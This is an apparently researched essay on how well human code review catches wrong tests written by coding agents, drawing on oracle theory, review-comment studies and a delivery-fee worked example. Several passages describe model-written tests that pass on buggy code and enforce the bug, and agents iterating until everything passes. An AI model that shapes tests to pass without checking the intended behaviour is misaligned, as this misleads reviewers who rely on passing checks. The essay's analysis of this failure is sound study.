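# Human review of test code and its limits as a check on agent-written tests

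## What is a reviewer of a test asked to judge?

Software teams check a change to a program mainly by running automated tests and by code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change before the team accepts it. Tests are also code, so the reviewer of a typical change has to read both the production code, which does the program's work, and the test code, which checks it.

Coding agents (language models that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction) can write both the production code and its tests. When every test then passes, the team learns that the code and the tests agree with each other. A reviewer usually still has to judge whether the tests check for the intended behaviour, meaning what the people who asked for the software want it to do, even if the code currently does something else.

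### Tests, reviews and agents

A unit test is a short piece of code that checks one small part of a program. It usually sets up the conditions, calls the code with a known input and verifies the result, as Bender explains in *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering. In Bender's example, the test has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and compares the answer with −3. The line that makes the comparison is an assertion, and −3 is the expected value. The test fails if the answer is not −3.

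Researchers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a function that takes a record of a program's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. In most unit tests the expected values serve as the oracle, so it is only as good as the knowledge of whoever wrote them.

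On the code-hosting site GitHub, a proposed change is a pull request, which contains the changed lines, the discussion and the approvals. Continuous integration (CI) automatically runs tests and other checks on every proposed change, so the page usually shows whether the tests passed by the time the reviewer opens it. Teams differ in how much approval they require. At Google, one reviewer's "looks good to me" is enough by default.

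Teams also measure their tests. One measure is coverage, the share of the code that runs when the tests run. Bender warns that it shows only that a line ran, "not what happened as a result". Mutation testing goes further. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If none fails, the mutant survives, and the team has found behaviour that no test checks.

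GitHub's Copilot coding agent is a fair example of how agents submit work. According to GitHub's *About coding agent*, it starts from an issue description or a chat message, works in its own temporary development environment where it can run the tests, then opens a pull request and requests a review. According to a later GitHub post, the agent requests the review only after iterating on its own work. So the agent has had a chance to make the tests pass before a person sees them. If a test failed along the way, the finished files don't show whether the agent changed the code or the test in response.

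### The delivery fee

Suppose an online shop charges £5 for delivery on every order, and the owner asks for delivery to be free on orders of £50 or more. An agent replaces the old code with one line, `fee = 0 if total > 50 else 5`, and writes three tests for it.

| Order total in the test | Expected fee | Result on the agent's code (`total > 50`) | Result on the code the owner wanted (`total >= 50`) |
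| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £60 | £0 | passes | passes |
| £40 | £5 | passes | passes |
| £50 | £5 | passes | fails |

All three tests pass on the agent's code. The £60 order takes the free branch and the £40 order takes the paying branch, so coverage is complete. But a customer who spends exactly £50 pays £5 that the owner meant to waive, because the agent wrote `>` where the request needed `>=`. The £50 test is wrong but passing, since its expected value contradicts the intended behaviour and the code has the same mistake.

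A weak test, by contrast, would still pass if the code were broken. The £60 and £40 tests are weak against the agent's mistake because they pass with both `>` and `>=`, though the £60 test would fail on the old code, which charged everyone. If the agent had written only those two tests, anyone with a mutation tool could have found the gap without knowing what the owner wanted. The tool would change `>` to `>=` and rerun the tests, and none would fail, which would show that no test covers the boundary.

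Restoring the £50 test kills the `>=` mutant, because the test fails on it, and the mutation score goes up. But this mutant is the correct program. Mutation testing treats the existing code as the reference and counts any departure from it as a fault to catch, so the agent can get a higher score by writing a test that rejects correct code.

Two definitions from Barr and colleagues make the difference exact. Let G be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and let D be the oracle in an actual test. D is sound if it accepts only what G accepts (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that G accepts (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). Suppose the correct fee for a £50 order is £0. An assertion that the fee is not negative is complete, because it accepts £0, but unsound, because it also accepts £5 or £17. An assertion that the fee equals £5 is neither sound nor complete,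 because it accepts a wrong fee and rejects the right one.

A wrong test can do more harm than a weak one. Both let a bug through, but the wrong test also fails when somebody fixes the bug, which makes it look as if the fix broke something.

### Why the code cannot expose a wrong test

Running the £50 test compares the agent's code with the agent's expected value. If both come from the same misreading of the request, the test will pass however many times it is run. To find the error, a reviewer needs the phrase "£50 or more" from the request, which does not appear in the code.

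Barr and colleagues sort automatic oracles by the source of their verdicts, and none of these sources is enough to judge the £50 order. Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge, such as that a program should not crash, and the agent's code does not crash. Other oracles derive from something that already exists, often an earlier version of the program. Regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what worked before, assumes that the earlier version was right. Here the earlier version charged £5 on a £50 order, so comparing against it would support the wrong test. Barr and colleagues treat changed requirements as a separate case because the new oracle must contradict the old one on at least one input. The remaining oracles come from a formal specification, but the shop owner wrote an English sentence. When none of these is adequate, Barr and colleagues conclude, "the final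 source of test oracle information remains the human". Pastore, Mariani and Fraser likewise hold in *CrowdOracles* that, apart from generic properties such as not crashing, oracles need human input in some form.

The argument requires a source outside the code, but that source need not be a person. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a case from a real Java library in which no person supplied it. The library's method for comparing two pieces of text wrongly treated "abc" as unequal to the same three letters held in a different kind of text object. When the researchers showed a model this code and asked for a test, it wrote one asserting that the two were unequal. When they had the model first describe what the method was meant to do, and then gave it that description in place of the code, it wrote a test that exposed the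 bug.

The description came from the buggy code, so the right answer must have come from somewhere else, presumably the method's name, `equals`, and the model's general knowledge of what comparing text means. That works for text comparison, but general knowledge probably can't settle whether a particular shop's £50 threshold includes £50. Zhao and colleagues report that their approach recovers the correct behaviour for a considerable fraction of the buggy methods, but not for all of them.

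Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often models write tests like the £50 one. They took 145 pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and injected faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then gave a model the old code, the faulty new code and the diff. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and revised it for up to six turns, until the test passed and covered those lines. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, as in the table above. They call a test "fault-enforcing" if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code, and "fault-revealing" if it does the reverse.

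Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests were fault-enforcing, and 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both, so they did not distinguish between the two. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code.

These rates probably do not carry over to an agent that has a request to read, because the model in this experiment had only the code and the faults were artificial. Whatever the rates, a generator that keeps only tests that pass on the current code cannot keep a test that reveals a fault in that code, because such a test would fail. Existing tools commonly repair or discard failing tests, and an agent that iterates until everything passes is under similar pressure.

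However, a test can pass on buggy code and still be correct. Zhao and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues' earlier measure for counting every test that passed on buggy code as misguided. Most such tests also pass on the repaired code, as the £60 and £40 tests do, because buggy code behaves correctly on most inputs.

### Tests that pass for bad reasons, before agents

People wrote bad tests long before agents did. For their 2015 paper *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah searched the records of 448 open-source sub-projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They collected bug reports that developers had filed against test code and marked as fixed, along with reports whose fixes changed only test files. This gave 5,556 reports from 211 sub-projects. They drew a random sample of 499, dropped 56 with too little information, and sorted the remaining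 443 by hand, which took more than 400 hours.

The two main categories come from Cunningham, a programmer who had written about bugs in tests. A false alarm is a test that fails although the production code is correct. A "silent horror" is a test that passes although the production code is, or could be, incorrect. Of the 443 reports, 428 (97%) were false alarms and 15 (about 3%) were silent horrors.

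In six of those 15 the test lacked a needed assertion, and in four the assertion checked the wrong condition or variable. In the remaining five the test never exercised the situation its author intended to test. One test in the HBase project had a loop with the wrong variable in its stopping condition, so the assertion inside the loop never ran. In two of the 15 cases the repaired test failed, which exposed a bug in the production code that the test had been missing. The researchers also ran FindBugs, a popular tool for spotting bug patterns in Java code, on 50 of the reported test bugs, and it detected none.

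The 3% is a share of reported bugs, so it doesn't measure how many bad tests pass silently. People report false alarms because they interrupt work. Vahabzadeh and colleagues found the small number unsurprising because a silent horror interrupts nobody.

The study's design also makes it harder to find mistakes like the one in the delivery-fee test. The researchers excluded any report whose fix changed production code as well as tests. A developer who discovered the shop's bug would probably change `>` to `>=` and the expected fee from £5 to £0 together, so the report would have been excluded. If the developer changed only the code at first, the £50 test would start to fail, and its repair would count as a false alarm. Most of the 15 silent horrors were weak tests, with no working check, and at most the four faulty assertions could have been wrong in the way the £50 test is. So the study is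 good evidence that tests pass for bad reasons in well-run projects, sometimes hiding real bugs, but it gives no rate for wrong expected values.

Later work has not filled the gap. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) found in *When Testing Meets Code Review* that test files are as prone to defects as other files, but this finding again does not separate wrong tests from weak ones. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) applies the term "silent horror" to model-written tests, but only 9% of the studies it covers report any kind of bug in test code.

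### What the reviewer has to bring

Bender tells Google's engineers that tests "require manual review" because "there are no tests for the tests themselves". The same chapter lists simpler reviews among the benefits of testing, since a reviewer of thoroughly tested code can check that each case has a passing test instead of working through every case in the code. Both pieces of advice make sense when an engineer who understood the request wrote the tests. In the delivery fee example, a reviewer who follows only the second will find a passing test at the boundary and approve the bug.

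Reading the £50 test closely may not help either. Bender recommends that a test be obvious on inspection, and this one is, since it checks that an order of £50 has a fee of £5. A reviewer can understand it completely, correctly note that it is strong because it would catch any change in the fee at exactly £50, and still not know whether £5 is right. To find out, the reviewer has to go back to the owner's sentence and work out the fee for a £50 order, which is zero.

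The step is easy with one rule and three tests. It is harder to tell whether human reviewers can serve as that outside source on real changes, when every test they see already passes.

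## How much attention do reviewers give to test files?

A reviewer can catch a wrong expected value only in a test they read. Most review tools record comments but not reading, so researchers have mostly measured attention by counting comments on test and production files. Spadini and colleagues made the first large count in 2018, before coding agents, so it describes how reviewers treat tests written by other people. Sun, Wu and colleagues repeated the count on GitHub in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026).

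### Comments on Gerrit

Spadini and colleagues took their reviews from Eclipse (a programming environment), OpenStack (software for running cloud services) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications). All three used Gerrit, a review tool where changes normally must pass review before entering the main code. The researchers downloaded 654,570 reviews and kept the 374,071 that changed source code. To compare comments, they also dropped reviews of 50 files or more, reviews with no human reviewer besides the author, and reviews with no comments.

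They then separated bundled reviews, in which production and test files change together, from reviews of only one kind of file.

| Files | Number | With a comment | Without | Comments per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production, bundled | 157,507 | 68,338 (43%) | 89,169 | 3.00 |
| Test, bundled | 102,266 | 29,327 (29%) | 72,939 | 1.27 |
| Production, alone | 74,602 | 32,875 (44%) | 41,725 | 1.64 |
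| Test, alone | 22,732 | 10,808 (48%) | 11,924 | 2.30 |

Spadini and colleagues summarise the bundled rows with an odds ratio. The odds of a comment are the number of files that received one divided by the number that did not. For production files that is 68,338 / 89,169, or about 0.77, and for test files 29,327 / 72,939, or about 0.40. The odds for production files are therefore roughly 1.9 times those for test files (they report 1.90, with an interval from 1.87 to 1.93).

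The paper describes test files as "almost 2 times less likely to be discussed", but this treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The probability of drawing a comment was 43% for a production file and 29% for a test file, so a production file was about one and a half times as likely to draw one.

Production files received more comments on average than test files, 3.00 against 1.27 per file, but these averages overstate the difference. Spadini and colleagues also computed Cliff's delta, which compares randomly chosen pairs of one production file and one test file. It is the share of pairs in which the production file has more comments minus the share in which the test file has more, so 0 means no difference and 1 means the production file always has more. The value was about 0.16, which the researchers call small. In about 40% of such pairs, neither file has any comments. A minority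 of heavily discussed files raises both averages. Among files with at least one comment, production files averaged 6.9 and test files 4.4.

Reviewers commented on 29% of test files when they reviewed them alongside production files, and on 48% when they reviewed tests alone. They commented on 44% of production files reviewed alone, and that rate was about the same when tests were included. The obvious explanation is that reviewers who have both kinds of file spend their effort on production code.

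I would not rely on the size of that rise, because these are different changes by different people. Someone who submits a change to tests alone may be reworking them heavily, which would attract comments. The researchers also dropped reviews without comments, which may have contributed to the rise. A one-file review stayed in the data only if somebody commented, presumably on that file, while a bundled review could stay in with a comment on only one of its files. But this filter should also have raised the rate for production files reviewed alone, and that rate barely changed.

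A bigger worry is that 89% of the comments in the full dataset (894,762 of 1,010,410) came from OpenStack. Spadini and colleagues pooled the three projects and did not report the comparison for each one, so their result mostly describes OpenStack's reviewers.

### The count on GitHub

GitHub lets each project decide whether a change needs review, and some projects let authors accept their own pull requests. Sun and colleagues chose six large GitHub projects: pandas (data analysis in Python), Moby (running programs in containers), Spark and Flink (processing large amounts of data), VSCode (a code editor) and TensorFlow (machine learning). From 213,511 pull requests, they kept the 68,892 that changed production or test files and had a comment from a human other than the author.

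| Measure | Gerrit (Spadini and colleagues) | GitHub (Sun and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bundled: production files with a comment | 43% | 36% |
| Bundled: test files with a comment | 29% | 27% |
| Bundled: odds ratio, production to test | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Bundled: comments per production file | 3.00 | 1.54 |
| Bundled: comments per test file | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| Alone: production files with a comment | 44% | 39% |
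| Alone: test files with a comment | 48% | 38% |

The main result holds up, since production files again drew more comments than the tests beside them. Sun and colleagues describe GitHub's reviews as "more balanced", and the odds ratio is closer to 1 than on Gerrit. This is because production files drew about half as many comments each as on Gerrit, while test files drew about a third fewer.

The reversal did not appear on GitHub, where test files reviewed alone drew comments about as often as production files reviewed alone (38% and 39%). As on Gerrit, test files drew comments more often when reviewed alone than when reviewed with production files.

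The projects also differ so much that the pooled ratio doesn't describe any one of them well. In bundled pull requests, the odds ratio was about 2.9 at VSCode and 0.94 at TensorFlow, where test files were slightly more likely than production files to receive comments. Only 236 of the 24,796 comments that VSCode's reviewers left over the project's history were on test files.

The order of the files may explain the gap. Gerrit and GitHub list files alphabetically, which tends to put tests last, and reviewers may be tired by the time they reach them. Test files might also get fewer comments because they are shorter. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, accounted for both possibilities in a study of 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. They modelled the number of comments on each file using its position in the list, the lines added and deleted,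 the number of people commenting, and whether it was a test. Later files drew fewer comments, but so did test files when the other factors were held fixed. The coefficients imply that the odds of any comment were about half as high for a test file (e^−0.707 ≈ 0.49), close to the inverse of the raw Gerrit ratio.

Shape of Code's blog post *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) refitted the same data with a different model and got a similar result of 50% fewer comments on tests. The model explained 36% of the variation in comments, and the blogger regards it as a rough guide. Other factors therefore account for much of what makes reviewers comment, but the gap between tests and production code has appeared in three datasets and under several kinds of analysis.

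### Do tests need less review?

Reviewers would be right to spend less time on tests if test files rarely had defects, so Spadini and colleagues checked this before counting comments. For files in Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, they recorded, over the six months before a release, eight properties that earlier research had linked to defects: the file's size, its earlier defects, two measures of how much it had changed (churn), and four measures of who had worked on it. They added a ninth property, whether the file was a test, and ranked all nine by how much each helps predict whether a file had a defect after the release.

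The ranking uses information gain, which measures how much knowing a property of a file reduces uncertainty about whether it is prone to defects. A value of 0 means the property doesn't help. Recent churn scored highest, at 0.753. Whether the file is a test scored 0.085 and ranked last in all ten rounds. From this ranking, the researchers conclude that test files are as prone to defects as other files and should be reviewed with the same care.

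The conclusion seems sensible, but the measurement has a weakness. The researchers mostly identified defect fixes by searching the messages developers attach to their changes for a bug number alongside a word such as "fix" or "bug". Developers who fix a bug in production code often add a test in the same change to catch the bug if it returns. If every file in a fixing change counts as defective, the test file does too, even when nothing was wrong with it. Spadini and colleagues do not say how they handled such cases, and counting them would make test files look more defective than they are.

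Like the bug reports that Vahabzadeh and colleagues studied, the model's data include only defects that somebody noticed and fixed, so the file with the £50 test would be labelled defect-free.

### What reviewers comment on

Counting comments doesn't show whether reviewers question a test's expected values. To find out what reviewers discuss, two researchers from the 2018 study read a random sample of 600 comments on test files and sorted them by purpose. Sun and colleagues did the same with 770 comments from GitHub, using categories based on those in the 2018 study.

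| Purpose of the comment | Gerrit, 600 comments | GitHub, 770 comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving the code | 35% | 54.8% |
| Understanding it | 32% | 20.4% |
| Social (thanks, approval) | 11% | 8.6% |
| Defects | 9% | 5.5% |
| Passing on knowledge | 4% | 4.2% |

The rest were miscellaneous. Comments about improving the code were mainly about testing practice, style, naming and unused code. On Gerrit, 14% of these comments were about which paths through the code the tests covered or missed. In comments about understanding, reviewers asked what something was for or why the author had done it that way.

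On Gerrit, wrong assertions made up 14% of defect comments, and defect comments made up 9% of the sample. Wrong assertions therefore accounted for about 1.3% of all comments on tests (0.14 × 0.09), or seven or eight comments in a sample of 600. With so few, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.6%, so the estimate is no more precise than "about 1%".

Spadini and colleagues counted roughly 182,000 comments on 125,000 test files. If the sample is representative, about 2,300 of those comments pointed out a wrong assertion, or one for every 55 test files. The count covers only reviews with at least one comment, so the rate across all reviews would be lower.

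Even that may overstate how often reviewers correct an expected value. Spadini and colleagues describe the group as wrong handling of assertions, "such as assertions of wrong scenarios", so it presumably includes comments that a test checks the wrong situation as well as comments that £5 should be £0. They also classify 6% of the improvement comments, another 2% of the total, as being about wrong assertions. Their example is a request to replace one form of assertion with another that reports failures more clearly, which would not change the expected value.

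Most of the other defect comments were about failing tests or setup. About 43% concerned tests that fail outright, for example because of a wrong file path or a badly configured mock (a stand-in for a part of the program that the test doesn't run). CI would catch those failures without a reviewer. Another 41% concerned less serious faults such as missing test configuration.

Neither study shows whether 1% is too low, because nobody counted the wrong assertions that reviewers were given. Almost every assertion in these projects may have been right, leaving reviewers little to correct, or reviewers may have missed many wrong ones.

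Defect comments make up 9% of the Gerrit sample and 5.5% of the GitHub sample. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that GitHub's reviewers look less hard, and describe them as more concerned with superficial improvements. But part of the difference between the two samples probably comes from how the comments were sorted. Sun and colleagues filed politely worded requests ("could you wrap this in...") under improvement even when they ended in a question mark. If the earlier researchers filed some of those under understanding, GitHub would show more improvement comments and fewer understanding comments even if reviewers on both platforms wrote the same things. The two categories together make up 67% of the Gerrit sample and 75% of the GitHub sample, a much smaller difference than either shows separately. The sorting was also hard to do consistently. The two people sorting the GitHub comments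 agreed on only 50.7% of them in their first practice round and on 77% after six rounds.

### Did automatic test runs draw reviewers away from tests?

Sun and colleagues asked whether reviewers paid less attention to tests after a project adopted GitHub Actions, the CI service GitHub introduced in 2019. A passing CI run might persuade reviewers that they don't need to read the tests. Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that adoption "triggered a sharp pivot toward production code". This matters for agent-written tests because agents usually submit their work to projects that already run CI.

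They dated adoption in each project by the first appearance of a GitHub Actions configuration file. They then took twelve 30-day periods before that date and twelve after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side, and lined the projects up so that each one's adoption fell at the same point. Their main model was a regression on the logarithm of the odds ratio (OR):

ln(OR) = β₀ + β₁ · time + β₂ · after + β₃ · time since adoption + β₄ · share of test files + a constant for each project

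The model fits one trend line before adoption and another after it. β₂ is the jump between the lines at the moment of adoption, and β₃ is the change in slope. A positive β₂ means that reviewers' comments shifted towards production code immediately. The constants account for lasting differences between projects, such as VSCode's general neglect of tests.

With all six projects in the model, β₂ was 0.283 with a p-value of 0.537. A jump at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time even if adoption had no effect. Sun and colleagues then removed VSCode as an outlier and reran the model. β₂ rose to 0.329 with a p-value of 0.007, which is significant at the 1% level. The slope did not change noticeably.

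The estimated rise in the odds ratio is about 33% with VSCode and 39% without it, so removing VSCode hardly changed the size of the jump and mostly removed noise. VSCode is noisy because it has only 236 test comments in its whole history, so its odds ratio for any month rests on a handful of comments or none. I think this is a decent reason to leave it out. Sun and colleagues give another reason, that VSCode's baseline is so different, but the constant for each project already accounts for that. They also made the choice after seeing the data, though to their credit they say so plainly and report both versions.

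Without VSCode, there is some evidence of a one-off shift, which would raise an odds ratio of 1.5 to about 2.1. Sun and colleagues suggest that projects work on their tests to prepare for the move, and that reviewers then turn to production code because the new system exposes its defects. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the jump partly reflects the end of a temporary increase in attention to tests, which is less worrying than reviewers coming to trust passing checks.

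They also measured two things for each project: the share of a pull request's changed test files that drew a comment, and the number of comments per changed test file. They took the median across pull requests for each month. After adoption, both medians fell at pandas and Spark, and Spark's kept falling. At Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the medians were at or near zero both before and after adoption, so they could hardly fall further.

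According to the abstract, both measures "reached a median of zero", which means only that at least half of the pull requests with test changes had no comment on a test. The wording suggests a collapse, but 27% of test files drew a comment across the six projects, and at that rate one would expect a median of zero with no change.

Sun and colleagues support the immediate drop in pandas and Spark with a p-value below 0.001 "for the intercept". In a model of this type, the intercept is normally the level at the start of the series, and a separate coefficient measures the jump at adoption. A significant intercept would show only that reviewers commented on some tests to begin with. The wording may just be loose, since the plotted medians do fall. For Spark's continuing decline, they cite the right coefficient, with a p-value of about 0.012.

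Timing is another difficulty, because Spark adopted GitHub Actions in August 2019 and pandas in November 2019, so the year after adoption was nearly the same for both. Anything else that changed how open-source developers worked in that period, including the start of the pandemic, would look like an effect of GitHub Actions. Many projects also already ran their tests automatically on older services such as Travis CI. For a project that switched, comparing reviews before and after adoption doesn't show what reviewers did when automatic testing first arrived.

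The other comparisons show no shift in reviewers' attention. The share of pull requests whose first comment was on a test file stayed at about a quarter. Sun and colleagues also compared the topics of 385 comments from before adoption and 385 from after. Defect comments fell by half, from about 28 to 14, and improvement comments fell slightly. But a chi-square test across all the categories gave a p-value of 0.184, so the change in the mix of topics could be due to chance. The fall in defect comments would probably pass the usual 5% threshold if tested alone, but singling out the most striking of six categories after seeing the results overstates the evidence.

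GitHub Actions may have reduced comments on tests at two projects where reviewers used to discuss them, but I think "sharp pivot" is too strong for the six projects as a group.

### What silence can mean

All of these counts use comments to measure attention, so they miss files that reviewers read without commenting on. Sun and colleagues point out that GitHub reviewers who are happy with the code often write nothing. Reviewers can also ask for changes in person, which a developer replying to the Shape of Code post says is common for awkward pull requests at companies where he has worked.

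The share of files that draw a comment is the product of two numbers:

share with a comment = share read × share of the read files that draw a comment

In Gerrit reviews that bundle test and production files, reviewers commented on 29% of the test files and 43% of the production files. They may have read every file and had less to say about the tests. Or they may have been equally likely to comment on any file they read, in which case the share of test files they read was only about two-thirds the share of production files (0.29 / 0.43). The counts are also consistent with a mix of the two explanations. They directly establish only that someone looked at 29% or more of the test files, at least in part.

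I lean towards the explanation that reviewers pay less attention to tests, though I'm not fully convinced. If tests naturally gave reviewers less to say, they should also draw fewer comments when reviewed alone, but they drew more on Gerrit and about the same number on GitHub. Several developers interviewed by Spadini and colleagues also admitted that they sometimes don't open the test files.

Other measures track reading more directly. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Meta records how long its engineers look at a change in its review tool, and a commercial tool from SmartBear has tracked viewing time since 2006 to identify reviewers who approve a large change after barely looking at it. These records cover whole changes, while eye tracking can measure attention to smaller parts. According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers divide the screen into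 areas, such as individual functions, and add up how long a reader's eyes rest on each one, counting only pauses longer than 200 milliseconds. That could show whether a reviewer's eyes stopped on an expected value, but not whether the reviewer compared it with the request.

Fregnan and colleagues partially checked whether comment counts follow attention. Besides counting comments, they asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of five files and recorded which files were on screen. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. Comments on real pull requests also decline from the first file to the last.

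In the same experiment, many reviewers missed a mistake much like the shop's, even though it was in production code. According to the comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code checked for `membershipLevel > 2`, so customers at level 2 got nothing. When that file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the mistake, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last.

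## Why do reviewers pass over tests, and does reading them first help?

After counting comments on test files, Spadini and colleagues interviewed 12 developers for the same 2018 study to find out how they review tests and what gets in the way. Four came from open-source projects (one each from Eclipse, OpenStack, Qt and another project), and the other eight worked for companies. The interviews lasted 20 to 50 minutes. The researchers based many of their questions on the comment counts, so the questions may have steered some of the answers.

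### What the developers said about tests

Several interviewees talked about who notices a bug. The Eclipse developer expected "a call from my manager" over a bug in production code but not over one in a test. Customers run the production code, but only developers deal with a faulty test. A developer at a company said he would get a good bonus by making sure his features shipped. He predicted that if companies punished bugs instead, reviewers would discuss tests far more than production code.

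Five of the 12 said they sometimes don't look at the tests at all because the presence of a test file is enough for them. The OpenStack developer explained that "you trust the developer who wrote it", and added that reviewers may trust too much. The shortcut has some basis when the reviewer knows the colleague's work, since someone who bothers to write tests has probably thought about how the code could fail. A test file is much weaker evidence of such thought when it comes from an agent that routinely adds tests to every change.

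Others found tests harder to read than production code. Three interviewees pointed out that a change to production code often edits existing lines, while tests are mostly new. The Eclipse developer gave the example of a comparison that changes from "greater than" to "less than", which makes a reviewer ask why. In the delivery-fee example, a later fix from `>` to `>=` would prompt the same question. The £50 test has no older version to compare with, so the reviewer has to think of the question unprompted. Tests are also longer than the code they check. One interviewee gave the example of a function that adds two numbers, which might need about fifteen test cases.

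Review tools make this worse. They show the changed files one after another, and one developer who reviews on GitHub complained of scrolling back and forth between the production code and the tests at the end of the list. Because the tools show mainly the changed lines, interviewees also found it hard to tell which test checks which function, or where a variable in a test got its value. Two of them download the change and open it in their own editor, but this works only if the project is small enough to set up quickly.

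Twelve interviews are too few to show how common any of these reasons is. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues surveyed 103 developers for *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), and at least 15 volunteered that production code matters more than tests. One said they get sloppier as a review goes on and would rather be sloppy with the tests. But the survey excluded developers who said they did not review test files, so its respondents probably take tests more seriously than developers in general.

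The developer who mentioned his bonus also said he would like to begin a review with the tests, but that authors "tend to test what they implemented and not what they should have implemented". His description fits the £50 test exactly, though he was talking about human authors in 2018. He took this tendency as a reason to read the production code first. However, if the author tested what they implemented, a reviewer who has just read the implementation will find that the test matches it.

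Even reviewers who read tests may be looking for something else. Five interviewees said a main concern was whether tests cover every path through the code, especially the corner cases. The agent's three delivery-fee tests would satisfy them, since one tests the exact corner case.

### Which files reviewers start with

Reading tests first might help if reviewers neglect them because they come last, when reviewers are tired and already know the code. Researchers call reading tests first "test-driven code review". In the 2018 interviews, three developers said they start with the tests and seven with the production code. Five of the interviewees sometimes skip the tests, including two of the three who start with them. In the 2019 survey, 18 of the 103 respondents always or almost always started with tests, 43 did so occasionally, and 41 almost never or never did.

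Two studies have looked for the habit in records of real reviews, and at first sight they agree.

| | Sun and colleagues (2026) | Bouraffa and colleagues (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 6 large GitHub projects | 100 Java and Python projects on GitHub |
| Reviews counted | 6,166 pull requests with production and test files | 4,059 pull requests with both, commented on out of alphabetical order |
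| What counts as test-first | the first comment is on a test file | every comment on a test file comes before any comment on a production file |
| Share | 25.67% | 29% |

Sun and colleagues need only one comment to classify a pull request, so a reviewer who comments on a test and then spends an hour on production code counts as test-first. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Not One to Rule Them All*. They required at least two comments from a single reviewer in the first round of review, so that other reviewers' remarks could not have influenced the order. The reviewer also had to finish commenting on the tests before starting on the production code.

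Their share is higher anyway because they applied the standard to a selected group. Of 23,241 pull requests, they looked for a test-first order only in the 10,377 (44.6%) where at least one of the reviewer's comments stepped back up the alphabetical file list. This excluded reviewers who went straight down the list, where tests usually come last. If those alphabetical reviews contained both kinds of file as often as the others and none was test-first, the 29% would fall to about 13% of all reviews with both kinds of file. The true figure depends on how often alphabetical order puts tests first, but 29% is clearly too high an estimate for reviewers in general.

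The 25.67% share of first comments that fall on test files is little evidence that a quarter of reviewers deliberately begin with tests. In the bundled pull requests of the six projects, test files received 90,690 of 375,688 comments, or 24%, so roughly a quarter of first comments would have landed on a test file even if reviewers had written their comments in random order. The two figures cover somewhat different periods and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the share of first comments mostly reflects the familiar fact that tests get fewer comments.

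The same reasoning may explain the one factor that predicted the share of test-first reviews. Sun and colleagues modelled this share monthly for each project and found that it fell as production changes grew (p = 0.004). They conclude that a large production change draws the reviewer's attention first. But a large change also gives the reviewer more lines to comment on, so the first comment would be more likely to fall on production code even if the reviewer had read the tests first and found nothing to say.

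Bouraffa and colleagues also found that reviewers who left the alphabetical order commented on a larger share of the files, 42.1% against 39.0%. This may not mean that choosing one's own order helps, because somebody who comments on many files has more chances to step back up the list. Thorough reviewers would therefore tend to end up in the out-of-order group whether or not the order helped them.

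### What position in the list does

Two developers interviewed for the 2019 study said they read files in the order the tool lists them to be sure they see every one. Reviewers who do this give less attention to the files at the end, and Fregnan and colleagues tested the consequences in the experiment where reviewers missed the membership discount.

The researchers wrote the five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, for the experiment so that no participant would already know the code. They put one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped the two files for half the participants by renaming them so the list stayed alphabetical. They asked participants to review as they normally would and did not mention the defects. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 completed it and met the criteria for inclusion.

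| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers at level 2 get no discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break`, so that the UK shipping cost is doubled | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the missing `break` was in the same direction but small enough to be chance. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, restate the first result as bugs in the first file being "64% more likely to be detected", which turns a fall in odds into a rise in probability and leaves out the missing `break`.

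The contrast may arise because a reader can spot a missing `break` from the code alone, since the neighbouring cases all have one. The discount defect shows only when the reader compares the condition with the comment above it, which states what customers should get. Checking a test's expected value also means comparing it with a statement of what should happen, so reviewers may overlook a defect in a test near the end of a list, as they did with the discount defect. With only two defects, this remains a guess. About 73% of participants said that the position of the discount file had not influenced them.

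File position explains only part of the neglect of tests. In Fregnan and colleagues' model of real pull requests, moving a file from the top of the list to the bottom lowers its odds of receiving any comment by at most 29% (e^−0.343 ≈ 0.71), whereas being a test file halves them. By these estimates, a tool that listed tests first would recover some of the missing attention, but less than half.

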